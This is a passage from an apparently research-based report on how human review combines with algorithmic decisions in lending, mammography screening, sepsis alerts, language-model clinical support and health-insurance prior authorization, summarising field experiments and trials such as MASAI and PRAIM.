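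The software had recommended refusal for 61% of the approved loans. Calculating the share of refusals that officers overturned also requires the total number of refusals the software recommended. Suppose officers approved 10,000 loans, including 6,100 that the software had recommended refusing. They overturned about 30% of its refusals if it recommended 20,000 in total, but about 6% if it recommended 100,000.

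Nobody can work out the real share, because the company keeps no information about refused applicants. It says Chinese privacy law forbids keeping it. The lack of data also rules out the comparison of lenient and strict officers described above, even though the lender assigns applications at random, because a researcher can't tell which officers are lenient without records of refusals.

According to the company, officers rarely refuse an applicant whom the software approves, though they may change the terms. The process therefore resembles one-way automation, in which people mainly reconsider refusals. Chen and colleagues argue that the missing cases don't affect their estimate of what officers add, because the officer and the software agreed on them. That argument is reasonable for estimating the lender's profit, but it doesn't account for applicants whom both wrongly refused.

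The estimate also understates the benefit of the software's correct refusals. If an officer approves a borrower the software would have refused and the borrower defaults, the calculation still counts part of the loss against the software. This makes little difference to profit here because the lender nearly always recovers the principal. At a lender that loses most of the money when a borrower defaults, the same method could make officers look much better than they are.

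### Soft information

The officers' written reasons show what they learned from talking to applicants. One noted that a client's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Another explained that a borrower's debts had grown because of a home renovation that was now finished. The software had more than 20,000 variables, but a recent increase in debt looks much the same in the data whether it paid for a renovation or covered losses.

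Chen and colleagues trained a language model to sort these comments by topic, then checked whether officers added more profit on loans where they had recorded soft information. They also looked at circumstances that might worsen officers' judgement. The figures below show how much more or less profit officers added in each case than on other loans, in percentage points of the amount lent.

| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in officers' contribution |
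|---|---|---|
| Officer noted family support | 12.7% | +0.5 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15.0% | +0.4 |
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25.3% | +0.4 |
| Officer discussed business prospects | 14.1% | +0.2 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.2 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1.5 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | 5.0% | −1.0 |
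| Officer was behind colleagues in approvals | 41.1% | −0.7 |
| Application came through staff in a remote area | 12.6% | −0.6 |
| Officer asked for documents the software had already processed | 17.6% | −0.5 |
| Officer decided just before or after a holiday | 5.0% | −0.4 |
| Officer decided at the busiest times of day | 25.6% | −0.2 |

The gains from soft information are small compared with the losses from other causes, and they may also be overstated. An officer who wants to lend twice what the software recommends has to justify it, so she writes a longer comment. Larger loans usually earn more in this calculation, so longer comments would be associated with higher profit even if they contained no useful information.

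Chen and colleagues' finding about document requests is a poor reason to keep documents away from reviewers. They treat these requests as a sign of algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust software even when it performs better. In their view, an officer who asks for bank statements the software has already read is wasting her advantage. But the laws described earlier expect a reviewer to consider the evidence behind a score, which she can hardly do without seeing it. The effect is also no longer clear once the researchers account for all the other features together.

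The largest loss came with borrowers who already had loans elsewhere. The software may be better than an officer at combining several debts, which would fit the results from the car lender. Neither study supports sending complicated cases to people, as managers often want to do, when the complication lies in data the software already has. In the trade credit experiment, discretion helped when there was little public data about the customer. A lender choosing cases for its review band could therefore look for missing information as well as middling risk.

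### Pay, pressure and personal ties

The Chinese lender put a large screen in a meeting room to show each officer's progress in real time. Officers who had fallen behind on approvals added less profit, as the table shows. This pressure applied to about two in five loans, so it probably reduced total profit more than hometown ties did, which had a larger effect per loan but applied to only one loan in twenty.

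Before 1 July 2024, the lender had no formal policy for evaluating officers, and they had reason to focus on the number of approvals. A new policy then based half of each officer's evaluation on that number and half on the default rate of loans from the previous 12 months. After the change, notes about family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains than before, and shared origins and remote applications no longer had a clear effect.

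But some problems got worse. Officers lost more profit on borrowers with several loans, and decisions made at busy times and around holidays began to have a clear cost. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers relied less on the software once their pay depended on quality, and that the decisions became more tiring. Falling behind colleagues also did more harm, perhaps because the number of approvals still counted for half. The lender made the change for everyone at once and separated its lending and sales departments at about the same time, so the researchers can't isolate the effect of the new policy.

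Experiments give firmer evidence that pay affects how loan officers judge applications. Agarwal and Ben-David (2018) studied a bank that began rewarding some loan officers for bringing in new business. According to Costello and colleagues, those officers disregarded soft information and relied more on hard data, and their loans later performed worse. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (2015), Cole, Kanz and Klapper had Indian loan officers judge real applications under different pay schemes. Rewarding good decisions and penalising bad ones made the officers examine files more carefully and choose more profitable loans. The effect was weaker when the reward came later.

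That last finding is awkward for a bank because a loan's quality may take years to become clear. To pay officers quickly, the bank has to reward something it can see at once, such as the number of approvals. The sampled file checks from the previous section would measure quality sooner, but none of these experiments tested them.

### Disagreeing at the right time

In a field experiment on loan evaluation, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025, *The Power of Disagreement*) compared people and software working together with each working alone. They varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about applicants and whether they could see the reasons for the software's recommendation. People and software together made better decisions than either did alone, though the size of the advantage differed across the four combinations of these conditions.

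In an interview for Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explained that the software was already very accurate and that the gains came from a fairly small set of cases. Seeing the software's reasons made evaluators better at choosing when to disagree with it, though they did not disagree much more often. They refused fewer good applicants without approving significantly more bad ones. Evaluators who disagreed too often made the results worse.

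The useful signal was self-contradiction, Wang and colleagues' term for cases where the software's stated reasons did not fit its own recommendation. Suppose it recommends refusing an applicant but lists a steady income and a clean payment record as the main factors. An evaluator doesn't need to know more about credit than the software to notice that something is wrong. Reasons helped here but did little for the clinicians in the previous section who saw heat maps, perhaps because a list of factors in plain words is easier to check against a recommendation than a coloured patch on an X-ray.

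Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* describes a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators improved significantly when they had both a large amount of information and the software's explanations, but more information alone was not enough. The combination led them to reconsider cases and notice connections in the data that they had overlooked.

These results are the strongest case for human review in lending, but they need careful interpretation. To count wrong refusals, researchers have to know whether the applicants the evaluators turned down would have repaid a loan. A bank that wants to copy the design should check how the experiment obtained those outcomes and whether its own applicants are similar. Because microloans are small, a review that improves decisions can still cost more than it saves, as the review-band calculation showed.

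LendingClub, a US online lender, randomly selected some borrowers for verification by staff. *Second Opinions*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, compares borrowers with identical visible credit profiles. Those whom staff checked received significantly higher interest rates, and the increases predicted defaults beyond what the software had predicted.

A higher rate can itself cause a default by making the loan harder to repay, which would make the staff's judgement look better than it was. *Second Opinions* attributes the result to better screening instead, but also considers that staff may have raised rates because they worried about blame or were unsure about the software. Each explanation could be true of some borrowers. A borrower whose rate was raised but who would have repaid anyway paid more for her loan and gained nothing from the check.

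### Where discrimination enters

Lu told Arizona State University that bias can come from the model, from the person or from the way they work together. A lender has to address the model's bias and a loan officer's prejudice separately, because training one does not correct the other.

Suppose a model recommends refusing 100 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 equally creditworthy women. Officers overturn 40 of the men's refusals and 20 of the women's, so the bank refuses 60 men and 80 women. A test of the model alone would not show this gap. If the same officers refuse men and women equally often when they judge files without the model, the gap comes from how they use its recommendations. If they also refuse more women without it, at least some of the bias is their own. A bank can distinguish these cases only if it records both the model's recommendation and the final decision, and has officers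 judge some files without the model.

Language models provide a clear example of bias in the software. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Bowen, Price and colleagues gave language models real mortgage applications and varied the applicant's stated race. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often, and charging them higher interest rates, than otherwise identical white applicants. Telling the models to be unbiased removed the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in rates. The study tested only the models, with no lender or reviewer involved, and ordinary credit models usually do not receive an applicant's race.

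A model that does not use race can still refuse one racial group more often than another. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2022), by Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, examines how much human discretion adds to this gap. They compared US lenders' decisions with the recommendations of automated systems that do not use race. Minority applicants had lower credit scores on average and received fewer automatic approvals. Differences in measured risk explained most of the gap in refusals, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points. Part of that remainder came from risks that lenders could see but the researchers could not, so unequal treatment by loan officers probably accounts for less than 1 to 2 points.

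This is reassuring about loan officers but not necessarily about outcomes, because low credit scores may reflect earlier discrimination. If they do, a system that relies on them will repeat the effects of that discrimination even if no one treats identical applicants differently. Lawyers call such unequal effects disparate impact. US credit rules no longer impose liability for it, as the section on accountability in banks explains.

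Evidence from the pandemic suggests that human review can put Black-owned firms at a disadvantage. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) studied US government-backed loans to small businesses. Black-owned firms got these loans mainly from automated online lenders, especially in areas with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their processing, they lent more to Black-owned firms, partly because automation removed human bias, but also because it made small loans cheaper to process and helped banks reach new areas. Because private lenders bore no credit risk, the study provides little evidence about how well people or software judge who will repay.

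For interest rates, the advantage of automation is less consistent. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022), by Bartlett and colleagues, reports more mixed results than Jansen and colleagues suggest when they cite an early version as evidence that automated lenders discriminate less. It estimates that Black and Latino borrowers paid over 450 million dollars a year more in interest than others with equivalent risk. On mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two big US mortgage guarantors, this gap in interest rates was about the same at online and traditional lenders. It was smaller at online lenders only for some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. Online and traditional lenders also differ in their prices and customers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having a person decide.

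Unlike these studies, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether reviewers would catch a discriminatory recommendation. About 1,400 banking and recruitment professionals in Italy and Germany made lending or hiring decisions with advice from software. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair system, but their own prejudices still had some effect.

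In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and they wanted guidance on when to override the software. The tasks were experimental and involved no real applicants, and people might take more care over an actual refusal. Still, a reviewer who sees one file at a time has little chance of noticing discrimination. If software refuses 15% of women and 10% of equally creditworthy men, someone has to compare the refusal rates of the two groups to see the difference.

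Lu and Zhang found that evaluators at the microloan company who had both plentiful information and explanations showed less gender bias, which offers some hope for individual reviews. However, this result concerns the evaluators' own judgement and does not show that they would have noticed a biased model.

### What borrowers gain or lose

Profit is a poor measure of how review affects borrowers. At the US car lender, customers whose loans the software underwrote paid higher rates, which hurt them, and defaulted less often, which helped them. Both effects raised the lender's profit. A customer who would have repaid in either case was better off with a human underwriter because the rate was lower.

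The Chinese officers offered more generous terms than the software recommended. Their loans averaged 161,846 yuan, compared with the software's 126,947, at an interest rate of 14.5% rather than 18.2%, and ran about eight months longer. Many borrowers will have welcomed this, including the 61% who might otherwise have received nothing. But they also took on more debt, and the study could not measure what happened to those who struggled to repay it.

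The lender counts a borrower as in default after ten days, then begins collection. If other methods fail, its collectors may contact relatives, friends or business partners to shame her into paying. China has no personal bankruptcy, and the lender generally recovers at least the principal. A loan repaid under this pressure can therefore count as a success for the officer who approved it. The same is true if the borrower's daughters paid, since their support was part of the soft information that made the loan look safe.

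Refused applicants are even harder to follow. In Lu's experiment, well-chosen overrides reduced the number of people whom evaluators wrongly turned down. The other lending experiments mainly measured loans that were made, and none of them followed refused applicants to see whether they found money elsewhere, paid more for it or went without.

These studies also lack the comparison a bank most needs. None randomly assigned applicants to either software alone or triage, in which people review only the uncertain cases, and then followed borrowers and refused applicants in both groups. Wang and colleagues came closest, but they tested people working with software, not triage.

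A large lender could run this test. To deal with selective labels, it would also have to lend to some randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse. If 500 such borrowers each had a 15% risk of default, and each repaid loan earned 100 euros while each default lost 900, the lender would lose about 25,000 euros on average. It should keep the loans small and choose applicants just beyond its usual cut-off, because defaulting would harm the borrowers too.

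## What human review adds in clinical decisions

Selective labels are a smaller problem in clinical research than in lending. A screening programme can follow the women it cleared as well as those it recalled, and cancer registries record the tumours it missed. Researchers can also randomly assign patients to different ways of dividing the work between machines and human reviewers. Mammography has the best evidence of this kind.

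### Double reading and interval cancers

Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram because one misses too many cancers. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* compared one reader with two on 257,671 Danish mammograms. The first reader found 63.7% of the cancers diagnosed within two years, while two readers, with arbitration when they disagreed, found 73.9%. Specificity was about 98% in both cases. Adding the second reader therefore found about ten more of every hundred cancers, but doubled the number of readings.

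An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after an all-clear and before the next screening round, or within two years of the last one. Readers missed some that were visible on the mammogram, while others grew quickly afterwards. Interval cancers tend to be aggressive, which is why Kristina Lång, who led the MASAI trial, told Live Science that their rate is a very good stand-in for breast cancer deaths. A programme that misses more cancers should have more interval cancers within a couple of years, but a difference in deaths could take a decade or more to appear.

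### The MASAI trial

MASAI is the strongest test so far of a triage design. Between April 2021 and December 2022 it randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard group, two radiologists read every examination. In the other group, a program called Transpara first scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total.

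*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists could see the program's score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots, but it hid the marks until the radiologist chose to show them. Radiologists were instructed to do this only at the end of the reading. Radiologists had to recall women in roughly the top 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They could take any difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

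Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The table combines these results with the earlier figures on detection and workload.

| Measure | With software | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
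| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the software group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and recalled only seven more healthy women. The increase in detection is too large to plausibly be due to chance (the confidence interval is 9% to 51%).

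### Why 12% fewer interval cancers is not an established reduction

The software group had 82 interval cancers and the standard group had 93, corresponding to the rates in the table. The ratio between the rates is 0.88, so many reports describe a 12% reduction. The Barcelona radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez called it a clinically relevant improvement in comments to Science Media Centre Spain (*A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves*, 2026). A panel of specialists noted that the reduction was not statistically significant (*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*).

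The panel's interpretation is safer. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is acceptably close to the old one. The researchers decide in advance how much worse the new method may be (the margin), and the trial succeeds if the results rule out anything worse. MASAI's margin was 20%, so the results had to rule out the software group having more than 1.2 times as many interval cancers as the comparison group.

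The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18. The interval lies below 1.2, so the trial succeeded, though narrowly. But it also includes 1, the value for no difference, and the results are consistent with anything from a 35% reduction in interval cancers to an 18% increase. A hospital can conclude that this way of reading is unlikely to cause many more interval cancers, but not that it causes fewer.

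Interval cancers are so rare that researchers would need a far bigger trial, with more than half a million women in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 12% reduction.

### Extra cancers and overdiagnosis

Interval cancers and those found at screening together total 420 in the software group and 355 in the standard group. Random assignment should have given the groups nearly the same number of tumours, so most of the difference of 65 is probably due to tumours in the standard group that nobody had found yet.

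The higher sensitivity in the table has two possible explanations. The software may have helped radiologists find cancers that would otherwise have been found at the next screening round or later, when treatment is harder. Or it may have led them to cancers that would never have caused any trouble, which is overdiagnosis, and the women concerned had surgery or other treatment they didn't need. Both would raise sensitivity, because every extra cancer found at screening counts as a success, so the increase is weaker evidence of benefit than it looks.

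The types of tumour support the first explanation. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive, and most of the increase was in small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and sometimes never do. Radiologists found no more low-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless, but nine more of intermediate grade. Later screening rounds will provide a better test. If the software mostly brought diagnoses forward, radiologists should find fewer cancers in that group next time.

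### What the radiologists did in MASAI

The program gave its top score of 10 to 3,800 women, but radiologists recalled only 1,110 women in the whole group. They had instructions to recall the 655 women with the very highest scores, yet they recalled 38.9% of them.

Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists should have the final say on recalls. Recalling everyone with a score of 10 would indeed have more than tripled the number of recalls, but nobody would use that cut-off in a program without radiologists. A fairer comparison would set the cut-off so that the software alone recalled about 1,100 women, then count the cancers found, but the trial had no such group.

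The trial also did not separate the effects of the software's score, its marks on the image and the change in how many radiologists read each examination, because the software group received all three together. Radiologists also knew which group they were reading for. The gain in detection grew from 20% among the first 80,000 women to 29% overall, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists had learned to work with the program and perhaps come to trust it more. More trust helps when the program is right, but the experiments with planted errors described earlier suggest that it could lead to mistakes when the program is wrong.

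*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that MASAI also did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis. Its results may not apply elsewhere, because all four sites were in one region that recalls few women by international standards, and most of the sixteen radiologists were experienced. The clinics did not record ethnicity, although up to 35% of the population they serve has an immigrant background, so nobody can check whether the program worked equally well across ethnic groups.

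The trial also tested one version of one program. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of past mammograms from Norway, compared two versions of a similar product. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given the top score stayed at about 45%. An update that looks like an improvement may therefore not help find the cancers that radiologists miss, and it changes which women get a second reader.

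### Germany: the PRAIM study

The PRAIM study is larger than MASAI but weaker as a test. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, 2025). Two radiologists read every examination, and each chose case by case whether to use viewing software with AI. Some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the software.

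The software labelled more than half of the examinations "normal" in the radiologist's list of cases. It also had a safety net. If a radiologist cleared an examination that the software rated highly suspicious, it displayed a warning with the location of the suspicious spot, and the radiologist could keep or change the decision. The safety net follows the sequence recommended earlier for serious errors, in which the person decides before seeing the machine's output.

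After statistical adjustment, radiologists using the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it.

Some radiologists used the AI viewer for examinations labelled normal, then switched to their usual software for harder ones, partly because the AI viewer lacked a zoom function they liked. The AI group therefore contained more easy cases. Before adjustment, the rates per 1,000 were 6.4 cancers and 44.5 recalls with AI, and 6.0 and 38.4 without it. The adjustment matters a great deal because the AI group had many more recalls before it and slightly fewer after it. Eisemann and colleagues tested their method in simulations and got similar results with several alternatives, but random assignment would have avoided the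 problem.

The extra cancers were also less clearly worth finding than those in MASAI. In situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2, could be due to chance. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that Denmark's screening programme also found more cancers after it introduced AI, with the rate rising from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 while false alarms fell. That comparison was not randomised either.

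PRAIM's best contribution is its record of what happened when radiologists and software disagreed. The safety net appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their decision in 1,077 of those cases, and 204 of those women had cancer. Nobody yet knows how many of the women in the other 1,156 cases had cancer.

Disagreements in the other direction show what radiologists add when the software labels an examination normal. In the AI group, the software gave 154,891 examinations this label. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of the women anyway, and 20 had cancer. That is one cancer for about every 7,700 examinations labelled normal, with 94 unnecessary recalls for each cancer found. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each of these examinations. If both readers took that long, finding each cancer took about 168 hours of reading.

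The label may have made the radiologists less alert. The program also scored the examinations in the control group, where neither reader used the AI viewer. Among the 107,164 it rated as normal, radiologists found 25 cancers, or 23 per 100,000 examinations, compared with 13 per 100,000 in the AI group. This difference is only a warning sign, because the numbers are small and radiologists may have moved odd-looking cases to their usual viewer. But if a programme measures what its readers add after showing them an all-clear, it may be measuring readers who are paying less attention.

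### Leaving low-risk mammograms unread

If a radiologist finds so little among the low-scoring examinations, a programme could let software clear them by itself. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations labelled normal, detection would have risen by 16.7% instead of 17.6%, recalls would have fallen by 15%, and radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer examinations to read. They did this calculation after the study, in which two people read every woman's images.

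A Spanish team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot tested the design prospectively in Córdoba. Allegretto reports the results, which appeared in March 2026, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The study included 31,301 women and used the same version of Transpara as MASAI. It compared standard double reading with a strategy in which low-risk examinations were treated as normal without human reading and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help.

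The second strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. For 31,301 women, that means about 31 more cancers detected and 220 more recalls. About one in seven of the extra recalls found a cancer, similar to the rate for all recalls. Both detection and recalls rose with ordinary mammograms but changed little with tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast.

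These results make the design look feasible, but the gain in detection came from the help that radiologists had with the remaining third of images. Leaving the low-risk images unread can only cause cancers to be missed, and radiologists could have had the same help while one of them still read those images. A programme needs to know how many cancers it would miss by skipping that reading, and whether the time saved is worth it. The American estimates by Bernstein and colleagues, described earlier, suggest that the answer depends heavily on the cut-off.

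Software already screens people with diabetes for retinal damage without a specialist. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which a program screened 900 people with no specialist checking its answers. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%, which met the targets agreed with the US Food and Drug Administration. The trial measured accuracy and did not follow patients to see whether they kept more of their sight. A later section covers Utah's pilot of software that renews prescriptions, which extends automation beyond image analysis.

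### Radiologist, software and both together

The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study is the most useful comparison because it judged the same mammograms, from 55,581 women, in several ways. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, reports that for every 100 cancers that two radiologists found, one radiologist plus the software found 104 (confidence interval 100 to 109) and the software alone found 98 (93 to 104). Both alternatives were therefore about as good as two radiologists at finding cancer. One radiologist with the software also led to 4% fewer recalls.

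Fredrik Strand, the study's senior author, told the radiology news site AuntMinnie that it was safe to say AI could now assist and replace radiologists' readings. The evidence supports him on replacing one of two readers. When "software alone" replaced both, the program's score alone determined which women got no further attention, but people still decided every recall. A high score sent the case to a meeting of two radiologists, who could see the program's output and decided what to do.

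The study applied each method to the same women, so it also gives a rough estimate of how much a single human reading adds. Adding one radiologist to the software raised detection from 98 to 104, or about 6%. This is a smaller gain than the second human reader added in the Danish figures above, as expected if software and radiologists find mostly the same tumours.

In Britain, researchers tested Google's software on past mammograms from 115,973 women. The first human reader found 7.54 cancers per 1,000 women and the software found 9.33, according to Imperial College London. The software also flagged a quarter of the interval cancers. But Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* reports that a third expert had to settle disagreements more often when the software replaced one of the two human readers. Arbitration therefore takes up some of the time saved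 by removing a reader. Because the mammograms were old, the study cannot show whether radiologists who saw the software's flags would have agreed to recall the women.

The ASCO Post reports that in GEMINI, a prospective British study, human reviewers rechecked cases where the software disagreed with the routine readers and found 11 additional cancers among 10,889 women, or about one per 1,000. Using software as an extra check on people in this way adds work but carries little risk.

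Triage by uncertainty has been compared with both software alone and radiologists alone only on past data. A team from Vara tested it on nearly 1.2 million mammography studies, according to Health Imaging. Software decided the examinations it could classify with high confidence, whether normal or suspicious, and referred the rest to radiologists. Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom were on the Vara team, say the combination did better than either the software or the radiologists alone.

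*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* averaged the results of MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study called AI-STREAM. It reported a 13% increase in cancers detected, with a confidence interval from a 17% decrease to a 55% increase, but advised readers not to use the figure because the three studies addressed different questions. Only one radiologist reads each mammogram in Korea, so although software raised detection there from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000, the result doesn't show whether a second human reader is still worth having.

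### Alerts for sepsis

A radiologist can check the software's answer using the mammogram alone, but a hospital doctor who gets an alert about a patient three wards away has too little information to check it and must decide whether to go and see the patient. The best-studied alerts of this kind are for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis can kill within days, and early antibiotics help.

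Hundreds of US hospitals used a sepsis model from Epic, a supplier of electronic patient records. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model scored a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who did not 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At the usual setting, it raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. About one alert in eight was correct.

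Human review could not have fixed this design. Doctors can dismiss a false alert, though they become used to doing so, but they get no alert to review when the model misses a case. Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024), found a deeper problem. When the researchers counted every score from a patient's stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. That fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with only scores from before a clinician ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent skill therefore came from signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

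A second system, TREWS, did better. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams and colleagues, 2022) covered 6,877 patients with sepsis at five US hospitals, all flagged by the system before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the other patients.

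This study compares quick and slow human responses, which makes it unusually relevant, but the responses were not randomly assigned. Clinicians may respond faster when a ward is quiet or when the signs of sepsis are obvious, and patients may do better for the same reasons. Some of the researchers also had a financial interest in the company that sells the system.

The firmest evidence comes from a much simpler alert, tested in a randomised trial with about 60,000 patients on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia (*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, Arabi and colleagues, 2024). The alert used a fixed rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. The researchers switched it on in one group of wards after another, in random order, while it ran silently in the rest. With the alert on, patients were 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days (confidence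 interval 7% to 23%). The trial tested the alert together with the staff's response to it, so it doesn't show how much a better-trained model or a faster response would add.

### Language models that advise clinicians

In the 2024 trial described earlier, access to a language model barely raised physicians' scores on written cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the model alone scored 92%, 16 points more than the physicians who could use it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the model's lead over physicians working with it was only 2 to 5 points. The trials differ in several ways, but on these tests adding a physician mostly lowered the model's score.

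A large part of a doctor's job is collecting facts from frightened or confused patients. A written case already contains the facts that somebody thought worth recording, so results on written cases do not show that hospitals should remove doctors.

The largest test with real patients took place in Nairobi at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied AI Consult, a tool that reverses the usual roles by having a language model check the clinician's work. The clinician examines the patient and enters notes, a diagnosis and a treatment, which the OpenAI model checks in the background. A green signal means no concern, yellow means there is something to consider, and red means the clinician should look again before going on, though the clinician still makes every decision.

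The study compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians rated a sample of the records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. When the clinics later contacted patients, the share who said they were not feeling better did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the two groups.

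The lack of a clear benefit to patients is not surprising, since most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does. But it means the result depends on ratings of written records, which a tool could improve by prompting clinicians to write fuller notes, without changing the treatment much. OpenAI staff also took part in the research. The design is promising because clinicians form their own view first and see a warning only when the model flags a problem, much like the safety net in PRAIM.

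The chatbot trial mentioned earlier, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, also reported mainly process results. Specialists who received the chatbot's report had shorter consultations, which helps a crowded hospital but does not show that patients got better care.

### From better process to better outcomes

Most of these studies measured intermediate outcomes, which can improve without patients' health improving. In two randomised trials of colonoscopy, software that highlights growths in the bowel raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, from 40.4% to 54.8% in a trial of 685 patients and from 20.3% to 29.1% in a trial of 1,058. Removing adenomas prevents cancer, but neither trial counted cancers. The extra adenomas in the first trial were mostly under 10 millimetres, and many of that size would never become dangerous.

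The table sorts the main arrangements by how close their evidence comes to patients' health.

| Arrangement | Best evidence | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sepsis alert, staff respond | Randomised trial | Fewer deaths in hospital |
| Trained sepsis model, staff respond | Observational (TREWS) | Fewer deaths where staff responded quickly, cause uncertain |
| One radiologist for low scores, two for high | Randomised trial (MASAI) | Interval cancers at most about 18% higher, possibly lower; deaths unknown |
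| Software highlights bowel growths | Randomised trials | Unknown; doctors find more growths |
| Software replaces one of two radiologists | Same images read both ways (ScreenTrustCAD) | Unknown; detection about equal |
| No radiologist for low scores | Prospective study in Córdoba, calculation from PRAIM | Unknown; detection figures only |
| Language model checks the clinician | Comparison in live clinics (Penda Health) | No clear difference; fewer errors in records |

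Only the sepsis alert, the least sophisticated system in the table, has randomised evidence of fewer deaths. MASAI provides randomised evidence of less work without extra harm, and of higher detection, which may or may not save lives.

All the randomised trials compare people who have software with people who don't, so they measure the effect of adding software rather than the effect of human review. To measure the effect of review, researchers would have to use the same software in both groups and vary only the review. ScreenTrustCAD comes closest, with its 6% gain from one more reader, but that figure comes from a single set of readings, and a panel of radiologists still decided every recall.

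A programme could run the missing trial by randomly assigning the mammograms of women with low scores to one radiologist or to none, but the trial would have to be very large to show a difference in interval cancers. Going by PRAIM, a radiologist might find between 13 and 23 cancers in 100,000 such examinations. If nobody read those mammograms, most of the cancers would surface later, some as interval cancers. At MASAI's rates, 100,000 women of all risk levels would have around 155 to 175 interval cancers anyway, and chance alone can easily move that number by a dozen.

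## Automatic approval and human refusal in health insurance

American health insurers often decide before a treatment whether they will pay for it, a process called prior authorization. The doctor sends a request with the patient's records, and the insurer checks whether the policy covers the treatment and whether the patient needs it, a test known as medical necessity. Patients can still get the treatment after a refusal, but those who can't afford it have to appeal or go without.

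Most of the new state laws on insurers' software lead to one-way automation, in which software may approve a request but only a person may refuse it. Insurers have a financial reason to fix software that wrongly approves requests, because those errors cost them money, but little financial reason to look for wrong refusals, which save them money and harm patients. Doctors also want quick approvals, so a law that still allows automatic approval probably meets little resistance. Wrong approvals can still harm people, because unnecessary surgery can injure a patient and other members pay for it through their premiums.

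### What five state laws ask of the reviewer

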